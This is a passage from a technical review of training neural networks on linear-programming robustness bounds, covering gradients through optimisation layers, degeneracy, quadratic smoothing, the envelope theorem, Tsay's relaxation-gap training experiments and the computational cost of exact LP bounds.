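Agrawal, Barratt and colleagues solve the system with LSQR, an iterative least-squares method that needs only products with $M$ and $M^\top$, so they never build or factorise the matrix. On a random semidefinite program with a 300 × 300 matrix variable and 100 constraints, the solve took 195.7 seconds and the backward pass took 191.7. The backward pass produced 4,515,000 derivatives from a system with 90,401 unknowns. It took about as long as the solve because, unlike in qpth, there was no factorisation to reuse.

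The cvxpylayers paper compared the complete layer with qpth in 2019. cvxpylayers ran on a six-core processor with 12 threads, and qpth ran on a GPU when the problem fitted. For dense quadratic programs with 128 variables, in batches of 128, the two took similar times. Sparse programs with 1,024 variables and 1% non-zero entries, in batches of 32, were too large for qpth's GPU mode, and cvxpylayers was about five times as fast on them. These figures are now largely out of date because later versions of cvxpylayers and newer layers such as diffqcp have much faster backward passes.

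### Why linear programs are the hard case

Amos and Kolter prove that a quadratic layer is differentiable for all but a negligible set of data, but they assume that $Q$ is positive definite, meaning that the objective curves upwards in every direction. A linear program has $Q = 0$. Its solution, when unique, is a vertex of the feasible region, where the number of independent tight constraints equals the number of variables.

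The tight constraints at such a vertex form a square system $Bv = \beta$, so the solution is $v = B^{-1}\beta$, which doesn't involve the objective $c$. As long as a change in $c$ leaves the same vertex optimal, the solution doesn't move. The adjoint solve gives the same result, because with $Q = 0$ it requires $B\bar v = 0$. Hence $\bar v = 0$, and the gradient with respect to $c$, which is $-\bar v$, is also zero. When $c$ changes enough to make another vertex optimal, the solution jumps there. The derivative with respect to $c$ is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where two vertices tie. By contrast, moving a tight constraint moves the vertex, and the same solve gives the gradient $B^{-\top}\,\partial\ell/\partial v$ with respect to $\beta$.

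The example network from the previous section shows such a jump. Replace the weight 2 on $x_2$ in $z_1$ by a variable weight $w$ between 0 and 2. Both neurons remain unstable, and eliminating the $z$'s and $a$'s leaves the problem of minimising

$$5 - \frac{w}{2} - \frac{4x_1 + (w - 1)\,x_2 + x_3}{2}$$

over the cube. For $w$ above 1 the solution is (1, 1, 1), and for $w$ below 1 it is (1, −1, 1). A loss that depended on this worst-case input would give $w$ no gradient on either side, and at $w = 1$ it would have no derivative in general. The optimal value behaves much better. It equals $3 - w$ above 1 and 2 below, so it is continuous and has a useful slope at $w = 2$.

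Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, attribute the problem to the KKT matrix, which they say becomes singular because a linear objective has no curvature. This is too strong. At a unique vertex where every tight inequality has a positive multiplier, $J$ is invertible even with $Q = 0$, and the adjoint solve correctly returns a zero gradient for $c$. The matrix is singular in two situations:

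- **Ties.** At $w = 1$ every value of $x_2$ between −1 and 1 is optimal. An interior-point solver tends to return a point in the middle, where neither limit on $x_2$ is tight, and then no equation in the system determines $\delta x_2$.
- **Degeneracy.** A constraint may be tight and yet have a zero multiplier, which makes its row of $J$ entirely zero. This can happen in quadratic programs too. ReLU at $x = 0$, written as an optimisation problem, is an example, and its derivative is undefined there for the same reason. Extra tight constraints at a vertex also cause trouble, because then the multipliers need not be unique.

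The way a verification LP is written can easily make it degenerate. One cvxpylayers template can serve every image if every neuron gets the same three inequalities, with $\sigma = \tau = 0$ for a neuron that is always off. However, such a neuron then has both $a \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$, and adding the same positive amount to both multipliers still satisfies the optimality conditions, so the multipliers are not unique. Writing $a = 0$ as an equation avoids this particular problem, but the program's structure then changes from image to image.

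At these points, cvxpylayers computes a least-squares solution of the singular system, which its developers describe as a heuristic. Deep-learning libraries also use a conventional value for the derivative of ReLU at zero. ReLU inputs are rarely exactly zero, but the duplicated constraints above make the system singular at every training step.

### Adding a small quadratic term

The usual remedy, which Wilder and colleagues proposed for linear programs, is to add curvature to the objective by minimising $c^\top v + \gamma\|v\|^2$ for a small $\gamma > 0$. They work on decision-focused learning, where a network is trained to predict the costs in an optimisation problem so that the resulting decisions are good, which requires gradients with respect to those costs. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) explains geometrically that the smoothed problem projects a point determined by the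 costs onto the feasible region, and that the projection moves continuously as the costs change.

For one variable between −1 and 1 with cost $c$, the LP solution jumps from 1 to −1 as $c$ increases through zero. The smoothed solution is $-c/(2\gamma)$, clipped at ±1. Its slope with respect to $c$ is $-1/(2\gamma)$ when $c$ is between $-2\gamma$ and $2\gamma$, but still zero outside that range.

In the example network with $w = 2$, the costs on the three inputs are −2, −½ and −½, and the LP bound is 1. Penalising only the three inputs gives the following.

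| $\gamma$ | Solution | Slope of $x_2$ in its own cost | Linear objective at the solution | Smoothed optimum minus $3\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.0625, 0.0625) | −0.125 | 3.44 | −8.28 |

With $\gamma = 0.1$, the quadratic term does not change the solution. *Quantitative Convergence of Quadratically Regularized Linear Programs* (González-Sanz and Nutz, 2024) proves the general result that, below a positive threshold, the smoothed solution is exactly the LP solution with the smallest norm. Its formula gives a threshold of $\gamma = \tfrac14$ here. So if the LP solution is unique, the gradient with respect to the costs remains zero below the threshold. The gradient can become non-zero only when the term is strong enough to move the solution off the LP's vertex, and the linear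 objective is then no longer at its minimum.

The smoothed solution may not give a valid lower bound for certification, because it is a feasible point of the LP and its linear objective is therefore equal to or above the LP bound. With $\gamma = 4$, the linear objective is 3.44, although the network's true minimum margin is 3. Including the quadratic term in the reported value makes it higher still. The danger is greatest when every neuron is stable, because the LP bound is then exact and any excess overstates the network's robustness.

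González-Sanz and Nutz also limit the size of the excess. If $v^*$ is an LP solution and $v^\gamma$ the smoothed one, the excess is at most

$$\gamma\,\big(\|v^*\|^2 - \|v^\gamma\|^2 - \|v^* - v^\gamma\|^2\big).$$

For $\gamma = 0.5$ in the example, this equals 0.5, exactly the observed excess. Wilder and colleagues give a simpler limit, $\gamma$ times the squared diameter of the feasible region, for relaxations of yes-or-no decisions, where every variable lies between 0 and 1. This simpler limit doesn't carry over to verification, where variables may lie far from zero. For example, minimising $-v$ for $v$ between 10 and 11 with $\gamma = 0.05$ gives $v = 10$, an excess of 1, but the simpler limit is only 0.05.

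Subtracting the penalty's largest possible value restores soundness. If $\|v\|^2 \le R$ throughout the feasible region, the smoothed optimum is at most the LP bound plus $\gamma R$, so the smoothed optimum minus $\gamma R$ is a valid lower bound. In the example $R = 3$, which gives the last column of the table. The bound remains useful at $\gamma = 0.5$ but not at $\gamma = 4$. Alternatively, one can smooth only during training and solve the original LP for certification, much as decision-focused learning drops the quadratic term at test time.

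The extra term also adds computation for cone-program solvers. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes two ways to handle a quadratic objective. The first converts it into a second-order cone constraint, which enlarges the program and typically slows the solver. The second keeps the quadratic objective and uses an embedding that is no longer self-dual.

Even where smoothing works, it may not help training much. Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization*, argue that the smoothed solution remains constant over large regions of the cost space, the flat parts on either side of the ramp. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) adds the quadratic term for linear programs, but notes that the gradient can remain weak even with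 this term, and adds another signal to stabilise learning. Mandi and Guns (2020), in *Interior Point Solving for LP-based prediction+optimisation*, replace the quadratic term with a logarithmic barrier. The barrier grows without limit as the solution approaches a constraint, which keeps the solution in the interior. This removes the flat parts, though the slope becomes very small far from a tie. The barrier solution is also feasible for the LP, so its linear objective has the same soundness problem.

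Mandi and colleagues propose changing the loss instead. One of the surrogate losses they test compares the predicted cost of the best decision under the true costs with the predicted cost of the decision the program selects. The selected decision's predicted cost is the program's optimal value. The standard gradient of this loss is the difference between the two decisions, so computing it doesn't require differentiating a solution. The certified-training loss likewise depends on the linear program only through its optimal value.

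## Does training on a bound need the gradient of the solution, or only of the optimal value?

The robust loss depends only on the optimal value of each linear program, so training needs the derivative of that value with respect to the weights (the value gradient), not the derivative of the solution. This helps a great deal because the zero gradients, jumping vertices and singular KKT matrices described above are all problems with the derivative of the solution. A solver that returns both the solution and the dual variables has already computed everything needed for the value gradient.

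### The envelope theorem for a linear program

Take the program that minimises $c^\top v$ subject to $Ev = d$ and $Gv \le h$, where all the data may depend on the weights $\theta$, and write $V(\theta)$ for its optimal value. A small change in the weights changes the value in two ways:

$$\delta V = \delta c^\top v + c^\top \delta v.$$

The second term seems to require the derivative of the solution. But the optimal dual variables satisfy $c = -E^\top\nu - G^\top\lambda$, so

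$$c^\top \delta v = -\nu^\top E\,\delta v - \lambda^\top G\,\delta v.$$

The solution must still satisfy the equations after the change, which means that $E\,\delta v = \delta d - \delta E\,v$. At a unique, non-degenerate optimum, an inequality with a positive multiplier is tight and stays tight, so it obeys the same rule, and the other inequalities drop out because their multipliers are zero. Substituting gives

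$$\delta V = \delta c^\top v + \nu^\top(\delta E\,v - \delta d) + \lambda^\top(\delta G\,v - \delta h).$$

The change in the solution, $\delta v$, has disappeared. What remains is the partial derivative with respect to $\theta$ of the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal{L}(v, \nu, \lambda; \theta) = c^\top v + \nu^\top(Ev - d) + \lambda^\top(Gv - h),$$

with $v$, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ fixed at their optimal values. This result is the envelope theorem. The individual gradients are

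$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial c} = v, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial d} = -\nu, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial h} = -\lambda, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial E} = \nu v^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial G} = \lambda v^\top.$$

The gradients for $d$ and $h$ follow from the familiar interpretation of dual variables as rates of change. The gradients for the matrices $E$ and $G$ matter most here, because the constraint matrix of a verification LP contains the hidden weights. De Wolf and Smeers (2021), in *Generalized derivatives of the optimal value of a linear program*, credit the matrix formula to a 1985 paper by Robert Freund, who proved it for programs whose primal and dual solutions are both unique.

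Researchers in other fields already use these formulas. *Bootstrapping Classical Systems with Quenched Disorder* (2026), a physics paper, takes the derivative of a linear program's optimal value directly from the solver's primal and dual output. *Generalization Bound and Learning Methods for Data-Driven Projections in Linear Programming* (2023) learns a matrix that projects large linear programs onto smaller ones. It trains the matrix by gradient ascent on the smaller program's optimal value, using the product of the dual and primal solutions as the gradient.

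The same answer comes out of the OptNet backward pass if the loss is the objective itself. With $Q = 0$ and $\partial\ell/\partial v = c$, one solution of the adjoint system is

$$\bar v = 0, \qquad \bar\nu = -\nu, \qquad \bar\lambda_i = -1 \text{ for tight inequalities and } 0 \text{ for the rest.}$$

Substituting these into the OptNet formulas gives the same gradients for $d$, $h$, $E$ and $G$ as above. The gradient for $c$ comes from the loss, which contains $c$ directly. An optimisation layer that outputs the solution, followed by a product with $c$, would therefore give the right gradient, but it would solve a linear system whose answer is already known.

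### Why the dual variables are needed

When the feasible set doesn't depend on the parameters, we can use a simpler rule, Danskin's theorem, and differentiate the objective at the optimal point while ignoring how that point moves. The theorem applies to the inner problem of adversarial training because the box of allowed perturbations doesn't depend on the weights.

Danskin's rule fails for the verification LP. The objective contains only the last layer's weights, so the rule would give every hidden weight a gradient of zero. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) gives a small example of the error. The problem is to maximise $-y^2 + y + 2x + 2$ over $y$, subject to $y + x \ge 0$. Danskin's rule gives a derivative of 2 with respect to $x$ for every $x$. At $x = -1$, however, the constraint makes $y = 1$ optimal, and the optimal value near that point is $-x^2 + x + 2$, whose derivative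 is 3. The constraint has a multiplier of 1 there, and adding this to 2 gives the correct derivative. The paper uses Milgrom and Segal's more general envelope theorem (2002) to handle constraints that depend on the parameters.

### What survives at ties

The derivation assumed a unique, non-degenerate optimum. When there are several optimal solutions or several optimal sets of dual variables, the optimal value may have a kink, and the formula then gives one of several possible slopes.

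If only the objective or the right-hand sides change, the kinks have a simple form because the optimal value is concave in $c$ and convex in $(d, h)$. Xu and Teng (2026) built a software layer that outputs only the optimal value. Their paper, *Structured Differentiable Optimization for Efficient Decision-focused Learning in Power Systems*, proves that every optimal solution is a supergradient for $c$ and that every optimal set of dual variables gives a subgradient for the right-hand sides. Each one defines a line or plane that touches the value function and never crosses it.

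Changes in the constraint matrix are harder to handle because the optimal value need not be convex or concave in them. De Wolf and Smeers give the example of minimising $x_1 + x_2$ subject to $ax_1 + x_2 = 1$ and $x_1, x_2 \ge 0$, where the optimal value is 1 for $a \le 1$ and $1/a$ for $a > 1$. They therefore use Clarke's generalised gradient, which contains the limits of the gradients at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. They prove that for a linear program this set is the convex hull of all products of an optimal dual solution with an optimal primal solution. The result requires that the program stay feasible and bounded under small changes to the matrix, and that the value be locally Lipschitz, meaning that it can't change arbitrarily fast. In the example at $a = 1$, every $x_1$ between 0 and 1 is optimal, and the formula gives the slope $-x_1$. These slopes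 range from −1, the slope just above $a = 1$, to 0, the slope just below it.

The same thing happens in the example network when the weight $w$ on $x_2$ in $z_1$ equals 1, the tie described in the previous section. The formula then gives the slope $-(1 + x_2)/2$, which depends on the solution the solver returns. The slope is −1 if the solver returns $x_2 = 1$, −½ if it returns $x_2 = 0$, and 0 if it returns $x_2 = -1$. As with ReLU at zero, any of these is a reasonable convention. None is guaranteed to point uphill, but a locally Lipschitz function has an ordinary gradient almost everywhere, so training should rarely land exactly on a kink.

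Some ties don't affect the gradient with respect to the weights. *Passivity Shaping over Frequency Bands* (2026), which applies the envelope theorem to semidefinite programs, requires only that all optimal primal-dual pairs give the same first-order change in the value, not that the solution be unique. The duplicated constraints on an always-off neuron, which made the KKT matrix singular at every training step, satisfy this condition. The neuron's multipliers are not unique, so the derivatives of the value with respect to $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are ambiguous. But a small change in the weights leaves the neuron off and $\sigma$ and $\tau$ at zero, so the chain rule multiplies these derivatives by zero.

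### When training still needs the solution's gradient

The envelope theorem covers only losses that depend on the program through its optimal value. In Xu and Teng's power-system models, one program sets planned generator output from forecasts, and a second corrects the plan once the true demand is known. If the loss is the final operating cost, it depends on the plan, so the backward pass must differentiate the first program's solution. The gradient of the optimal value is enough if the loss instead compares the first program's optimal cost with the optimal cost under a perfect forecast.

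Certified training would need the solution's gradient in a few cases. One is training on the real network's loss at the worst-case input found by the LP, because that loss would depend on where the solution lies. Even then, one could avoid needing the gradient by holding the input fixed during the backward pass, as adversarial training does with the point found by an attack. Another case is computing second derivatives of the bound, which requires the solution's derivative because the first derivative contains $v$, $\nu$ and $\lambda$.

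With the quadratic smoothing from the previous section, whether training needs the gradient of the solution depends on which quantity the loss uses. The gradient of the smoothed program's optimal value again comes from differentiating the Lagrangian, and subtracting the constant $\gamma R$ from that value gives a valid bound without an adjoint solve. Training on the original linear objective evaluated at the smoothed solution would require differentiating the solution, because this quantity isn't the optimal value of either program. For a bound-based loss, smoothing therefore adds a difficulty without any benefit, except perhaps rounding off the kinks.

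### Two channels from the weights to the bound

A hidden weight affects the LP bound both directly, through the equation $z = Wa + b$, and indirectly, through the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$. The full derivative therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{dV}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}\bigg|_{l,u \text{ fixed}} + \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial l_i}\frac{dl_i}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial u_i}\frac{du_i}{d\theta}\right),$$

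where the sum runs over the unstable neurons.

The factors $\partial V/\partial l_i$ and $\partial V/\partial u_i$ follow from the multiplier $\lambda_i$ on the sloping side of the triangle, $a_i \le u_i(z_i - l_i)/(u_i - l_i)$. Differentiating the Lagrangian gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial u_i} = \lambda_i\,\frac{l_i\,(z_i - l_i)}{(u_i - l_i)^2} \le 0, \qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial l_i} = \lambda_i\,\frac{u_i\,(u_i - z_i)}{(u_i - l_i)^2} \ge 0.$$

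The signs confirm that widening the pre-activation bounds can lower the LP bound but not raise it. If a neuron's sloping constraint is slack at the LP optimum, $\lambda_i$ is zero and small changes in that neuron's bounds have no effect.

The example network shows both channels at work. Its first pre-activation is $z_1 = 2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$, and the LP bound of 1 occurs at $x = (1, 1, 1)$, where $z_1 = 3$. The sloping side has slope ½ and multiplier 1, so raising $z_1$ by a small amount lowers the bound by half that amount. Raising the weight on $x_j$ by $\delta$ raises $z_1$ by $\delta x_j$. The direct channel therefore contributes

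$$-\tfrac12\,(1, 1, 1) = (-0.5, -0.5, -0.5).$$

For the second channel, put $l = -5$, $u = 5$, $z = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$ into the formulas. They give $\partial V/\partial u = -0.4$ and $\partial V/\partial l = 0.1$. The upper bound $u$ is the sum of the absolute weights, so its derivative with respect to the three weights is $(1, 1, -1)$. The derivative of $l$ is $(-1, -1, 1)$. This channel contributes

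$$-0.4\,(1, 1, -1) + 0.1\,(-1, -1, 1) = (-0.5, -0.5, +0.5),$$

and the total is $(-1, -1, 0)$.

Solving the program again confirms the total. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the bound from 1 to 0.9. Changing the third weight from −1 to −1.1 leaves the bound at 1, because $z_1$ falls by 0.1 at the solution while $u$ rises by 0.1, and the effects cancel. If we had treated $l$ and $u$ as constants, the gradient would have wrongly indicated an improvement of 0.05.

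| Quantity | Value | Gradient for the weights of $z_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum margin | 3 | (−1, −1, −1) |
| LP bound | 1 | (−1, −1, 0) |
| LP bound, with $l$ and $u$ treated as constants | 1 | (−0.5, −0.5, −0.5) |
| IBP bound | −1 | (−1, −1, +1) |

Making the third weight more negative would increase the true margin, but the IBP gradient has the opposite sign, so training on IBP would shrink this weight towards zero. The LP gradient is zero, halfway between the other two. It falls exactly halfway only because this neuron has $l = -u$, which puts the top of the triangle midway between $z$ and $u$. The example shows that the gradient of a loose bound can have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size, but one small example doesn't show that the LP gives better gradients in general.

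### When the pre-activation bounds are also LP values

The gradients of $l$ and $u$ in the example, which we computed by interval arithmetic, are also gradients of the optimal values of linear programs. The upper bound on $z_1$ is the maximum of $2x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3$ over the cube, a linear program whose solution is $(1, 1, -1)$. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of that maximum with respect to the weights is the solution. Similarly, the lower bound is the minimum over the cube, and its gradient is the solution $(-1, -1, 1)$. The total gradient in the example is therefore a weighted sum of the solutions of three linear programs, with weights −0.5, −0.4 and 0.1.

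For deeper layers, the linear programs that tighten each neuron's pre-activation bounds give different results from interval arithmetic. These programs have value gradients too, and they depend on the weights both directly and through the bounds of the neurons before them. The backward pass then works as follows:

1. Solve all the programs in the forward pass, layer by layer, and store their primal and dual solutions.
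2. Start from the final program. Its multipliers give the derivative of the LP bound with respect to every $l_i$ and $u_i$ that it uses.
3. Move to the last hidden layer. For each bound there with a non-zero derivative, multiply that derivative by the value gradient of the program that produced the bound. Add the results to the gradients of the weights and of the earlier layers' bounds.
4. Repeat for each earlier layer.

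The procedure handles each program once, because by the time it reaches a bound, it has already added up that bound's effects on all later programs. This is ordinary backpropagation with a linear program at each node, and no step requires solving a linear system. The procedure skips every program whose bound has no effect, including those for any neuron whose sloping side has a zero multiplier in all later programs. Its main demands are the time to solve up to two programs for every hidden neuron in the forward pass and the memory to store their solutions.

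Automatic differentiation can compute this gradient. After each solve, one computes the Lagrangian as an ordinary expression, treating $v$, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ as constants and the weights and earlier bounds as variables. Its value equals the optimal value because the equations hold exactly and complementary slackness makes the inequality terms zero. Its derivative is the gradient of the optimal value, including both the direct effect of the weights and their effect through the earlier bounds. This needs no special backward rule, although a solver that stops early will make the value slightly inaccurate.

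### Training on the gap of a linear relaxation

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, trained networks with gradients of this kind. The networks are surrogate models, which approximate a function so that an optimiser can search the approximation. To find the input with the lowest output, one writes the trained ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with a binary variable for each unstable neuron. The branch-and-bound solver runs faster if the network has few unstable neurons and a tight linear relaxation.

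Tsay relaxes each binary variable to a value between 0 and 1. Eliminating the relaxed variable from the constraints leaves exactly the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, so each neuron has the same feasible region as in the verification LP. The pre-activation bounds come from IBP over the function's whole domain.

The new term in the training loss is the gap between the network's output and the value of this relaxation at a training point $x_i$:

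$$\text{gap}(x_i) = f(x_i) - V(x_i), \qquad V(x_i) = \text{minimum relaxed output with the input fixed at } x_i.$$

The real network has one output at $x_i$, but the relaxation allows a range of outputs because each neuron may take any value in its triangle. The gap measures how far the output could fall as a result. The training loss is the mean squared error plus a multiple of the average gap. Tsay found that evaluating the gap at a single point in each batch can be enough.

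$V(x_i)$ is not a robustness bound, because it fixes the input and a robustness bound must minimise over it. In the example network with the input fixed at the origin, each ReLU output can rise to 2.5, so the relaxed margin is 9 − 5 = 4. This overstates the network's robustness, since the true minimum over the cube is 3. Minimising over the input as well lowers the relaxed margin to 1. The networks in Tsay's experiments also have no classes or margins, and their loss measures how accurately they predict a number or a distribution.

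The gradient computation would carry over to verification almost unchanged. Tsay avoids a custom backward pass by building a proxy from the solver's output:

$$P(\theta) = \sum_k \nu^{(k)\top}\big(W^{(k)} a^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}\big), \qquad \tilde V = P - \text{sg}[P] + V.$$

The dual variables $\nu$ and the activations $a$ come from the LP and are constants. The stop-gradient operator, sg, returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero. In the forward pass, $P$ and sg[$P$] cancel, leaving the solver's value $V$. In the backward pass, only $P$ has a derivative, which gives the direct channel of the value gradient. The gradient for a bias is its dual variable, and the gradient for a weight is that dual variable times the activation the weight multiplies.

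Anyone who copies the method should check the signs. Tsay's Lagrangian uses the convention of the envelope theorem above, in which the derivative of the value with respect to $h$ is minus the multiplier, but the gradient formula that follows has a plus sign. The formula and the proxy are correct if the dual variables are shadow prices (the rates at which the optimum changes as the right-hand side increases), but not if they are the multipliers in the Lagrangian. Mixing the two conventions reverses the LP gradient and would widen the gap. Changing one bias slightly and solving the LP again is enough to catch the mistake.

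Tsay also overstates how much computation the value gradient saves. The paper compares it with computing the derivative of the whole LP solution with respect to every network parameter, which would take far more computation. OptNet and cvxpylayers never compute that full derivative, so using the value gradient instead saves only one adjoint solve. That saving is small for qpth, which reuses its factorisation, and large for the original cvxpylayers.

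### The frozen bounds and their replacement

The proxy treats $l$ and $u$ as constants, so it omits the second channel. Tsay instead proposes a penalty on the average width $u - l$ over all hidden neurons, which is computable with IBP and automatically differentiable. Minimising the width pushes $u$ down and $l$ up, as the second channel would. However, the penalty uses one constant $\alpha$ for all the bounds, while the exact gradient gives each bound its own weight, $\partial V/\partial u_i$ or $\partial V/\partial l_i$.

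In the example network, the width penalty can replace the second channel for the weights of $z_1$. The width is 10 and its gradient is $(2, 2, -2)$, so $\alpha = \tfrac14$ reproduces the missing $(-0.5, -0.5, +0.5)$ exactly. The penalty fails for the bias, because raising the bias moves $l$ and $u$ up together and leaves the width unchanged, while the exact second channel contributes −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. In a larger network, no single $\alpha$ would be right for all neurons, and the penalty would also shrink the bounds of neurons that have no effect on the LP.

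Tsay acknowledges that the exact term is feasible, but argues that it would double the information needed from each LP solve and require the full table of derivatives of the IBP bounds. This seems too pessimistic, because the extra multipliers come from the same solve, and automatic differentiation needs only one backward pass through the IBP calculation, which the width penalty already requires. Using the whole Lagrangian as the proxy, with $l$ and $u$ left as variables, would include both channels. Tsay didn't test this version, so the effect of the approximation on the results is unknown.

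### What the surrogate experiments found

Tsay first trained networks on standard test functions with two inputs (Himmelblau, Peaks and Ackley), using two, three or five hidden layers of 25 neurons. An ordinary run took 70 to 108 seconds on average, depending on depth. The LP-gap term on its own made training 4.5 to 11 times slower, with the largest slowdown for the deepest networks. (The paper's discussion gives a higher range of 5 to 20 times.) The open-source solver HiGHS solved each LP in milliseconds on a CPU, but the time added up over many batches. The width penalty made training 1.4 to 2.5 times slower.

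The table shows the five-layer networks at the weakest regularisation strength, $10^{-4}$. The training time and test error are relative to an unregularised network and averaged over the three functions. The other columns are for the Ackley function, the hardest of the three. The stability penalty adds up how far each unstable neuron's bounds would have to move to make the neuron stable.

| Extra term | Training time | Test error | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | MILP solve time |
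|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s |
| Width | 2.5 | 0.78 | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s |
| Stability | 3.0 | 0.80 | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s |
| LP gap | 10.9 | 0.90 | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Width and LP gap | 10.3 | 0.89 | 100 | about 0 | 2.5 s |

With mild regularisation, the average test error fell slightly, but stronger regularisation increased it. At a strength of $10^{-2}$, the LP-gap term multiplied the five-layer networks' average test error by 33, and the combination multiplied it by 43.

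The LP-gap term almost eliminated the gap but left every neuron unstable, so the solver still had many binary variables to branch on. Tsay explains that the term tightens the relaxation without encouraging stability. Freezing the bounds probably contributes, because the gradient then omits any benefit from narrowing them. The width penalty makes some neurons stable, and the two terms together reduced the solve time far more than either alone.

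The near-zero gap in the table is for the complete optimisation problem, where the input is free. This gap is the most relevant to verification, because minimising a network's output over a box has the same form as finding its smallest margin. The gap at individual points can't vanish everywhere for a nonconvex function like Ackley's. With the bounds fixed, $V(x)$ is a convex function of the input that never exceeds the network's output, so it could equal the output everywhere only if the network were convex. For the overall gap to be zero, $V(x)$ needs to match the output only at the output's lowest point. Tsay warns that reducing the gap at training points doesn't guarantee a smaller overall gap, but in these experiments it usually produced one.

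It is less clear that the LP solves justified the extra training time. With a stronger width penalty of $10^{-3}$ and no linear programs, the five-layer Ackley network took 2.46 seconds to optimise, about the same as the 2.53 seconds for the weak combination in the table. The average test error was 1.75 times the baseline, compared with 0.89 times for the weak combination, but training took 1.7 times as long as the baseline rather than 10.3 times. For these networks, the LP term gave a better trade-off between accuracy and tightness but took about six times as long to train.

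The method that needs less computation did better in a second set of experiments. The task was to choose which of 50 or 75 facilities to open when demand is uncertain, and the network predicted 50 quantiles of the resulting cost. Since the network had many outputs, the LP-gap term used a random non-negative combination of them at each step. The table gives results for five-layer networks on the 50-facility problem. A lower prediction loss means the quantiles fit better.

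| Extra term and strength | Prediction loss | Unstable neurons | Relaxation gap | MILP solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 125 | 2,469,370 | 702 s |
| Width, $10^{-2}$ | 2.86 | 19 | 756 | 0.19 s |
| LP gap, $10^{-3}$ | 3.33 | 125 | 49,816 | 239 s |
| LP gap, $10^{-2}$ | 8.76 | 125 | 14,304 | 50 s |
| Width and LP gap, $10^{-3}$ | 2.91 | 48 | 398 | 0.39 s |
| Width and LP gap, $10^{-2}$ | 23.18 | 23 | 183 | 0.06 s |

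Here the width penalty alone gave the best predictions in the table and a program that the solver solved in a fifth of a second. The combination at $10^{-3}$ reached a smaller gap but did not improve the solve time or the predictions. At $10^{-2}$ the combination ruined the network, so its fast solve time is meaningless. The results for 75 facilities were similar. The width penalty reduced the solve time from 1,395 seconds to 0.21, and the combination at $10^{-3}$ reduced it to 0.33.

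Tsay's experiments therefore show that gradients from LP dual variables work in training and can make a relaxation much tighter, but that a simple penalty on interval bounds can achieve much of the same benefit. The comparison may understate the benefit of linear programs, because Tsay's gradient leaves out one of its two channels and the pre-activation bounds always come from IBP. Training a robust classifier would also require many more solves. The robust loss needs one LP for each rival class of each training example, plus any LPs used to tighten the pre-activation bounds, whereas the gap term can work with one LP per batch.

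### Has anyone trained a robust classifier this way?

No published work seems to have trained a robust classifier by solving the verification LP during training and differentiating its optimal value, although a brief search could have missed an example. Related work has either solved LPs for a different task or trained robust classifiers without solving any.

The closest examples of training with a solved program come from robotics. *Constrained Feedforward Neural Network Training via Reachability Analysis* (2021) computes the set of outputs a network can produce from a given set of inputs, and trains the network to keep that set away from unsafe outputs. It represents the sets as constrained zonotopes, which are boxes cut by linear equations and then stretched or sheared by an affine map. The training loss is the result of a linear program that checks whether the reachable and unsafe sets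 intersect, and it is negative when they don't. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) extends the idea to non-convex input and unsafe sets. It computes the network's exact reachable set, backpropagates through an LP-based collision loss, and stops training once a MILP confirms that the network is safe. Like certified training, both methods train on a whole set of inputs at once. But they are meant for safe controllers and motion plans, and don't cover image classifiers with a separate perturbation box around every training example.

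*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) has the nearest counterpart to Tsay's gap term for robust classifiers. It adds two regularisers that encourage tighter relaxations during training, based on the fact that a relaxation is exact if the real network can also produce the relaxation's optimal solution. Its relaxation replaces the network with a linear one in which an adversary may perturb both the input and the hidden pre-activations. The optimal solution is then a forward pass of the clean image plus the accumulated effect of those perturbations, so the method doesn't need a general LP solver.

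## What do exact linear-program bounds cost, and how much tighter are they?

Once a solver has returned the primal and dual solutions, computing the gradient of the LP bound takes almost no further work. The computing resources needed to train on the bound therefore go mostly to solving the programs, and depend on how many there are, how long each one takes, and how much has to stay in memory until the backward pass.

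### Counting the programs

The first hidden layer needs no linear programs. Its pre-activations are affine functions of an input that ranges over a box, so interval arithmetic already gives their exact limits. From the second hidden layer on, each neuron needs one program for its lower limit and one for its upper limit, and the output needs one program for each rival class. With $n_k$ neurons in hidden layer $k$ and $C$ classes, one example requires

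$$2\,(n_2 + n_3 + \dots + n_{K-1}) + (C - 1)$$

programs. Every weight update changes the constraints, so the trainer has to solve them all again the next time it visits the example.

A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten classes needs 200 + 9 = 209 linear programs per example. One pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images therefore requires solving about 12.5 million programs. Assuming each takes 5 milliseconds, a pass takes about 17 core-hours and a hundred passes take 73 core-days. Each weight update on a batch of 128 images requires first solving 26,752 programs.

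Of the 209 programs, 200 compute pre-activation bounds. Taking those bounds from a faster method and solving only the nine final programs would require 540,000 programs per pass, or 45 core-minutes at the same speed. Solving hidden-layer programs only for the neurons that the faster method leaves unstable would require a number in between, and the final bounds would be as tight as if all 209 were solved, because the constraints for a stable neuron don't contain $l$ or $u$.

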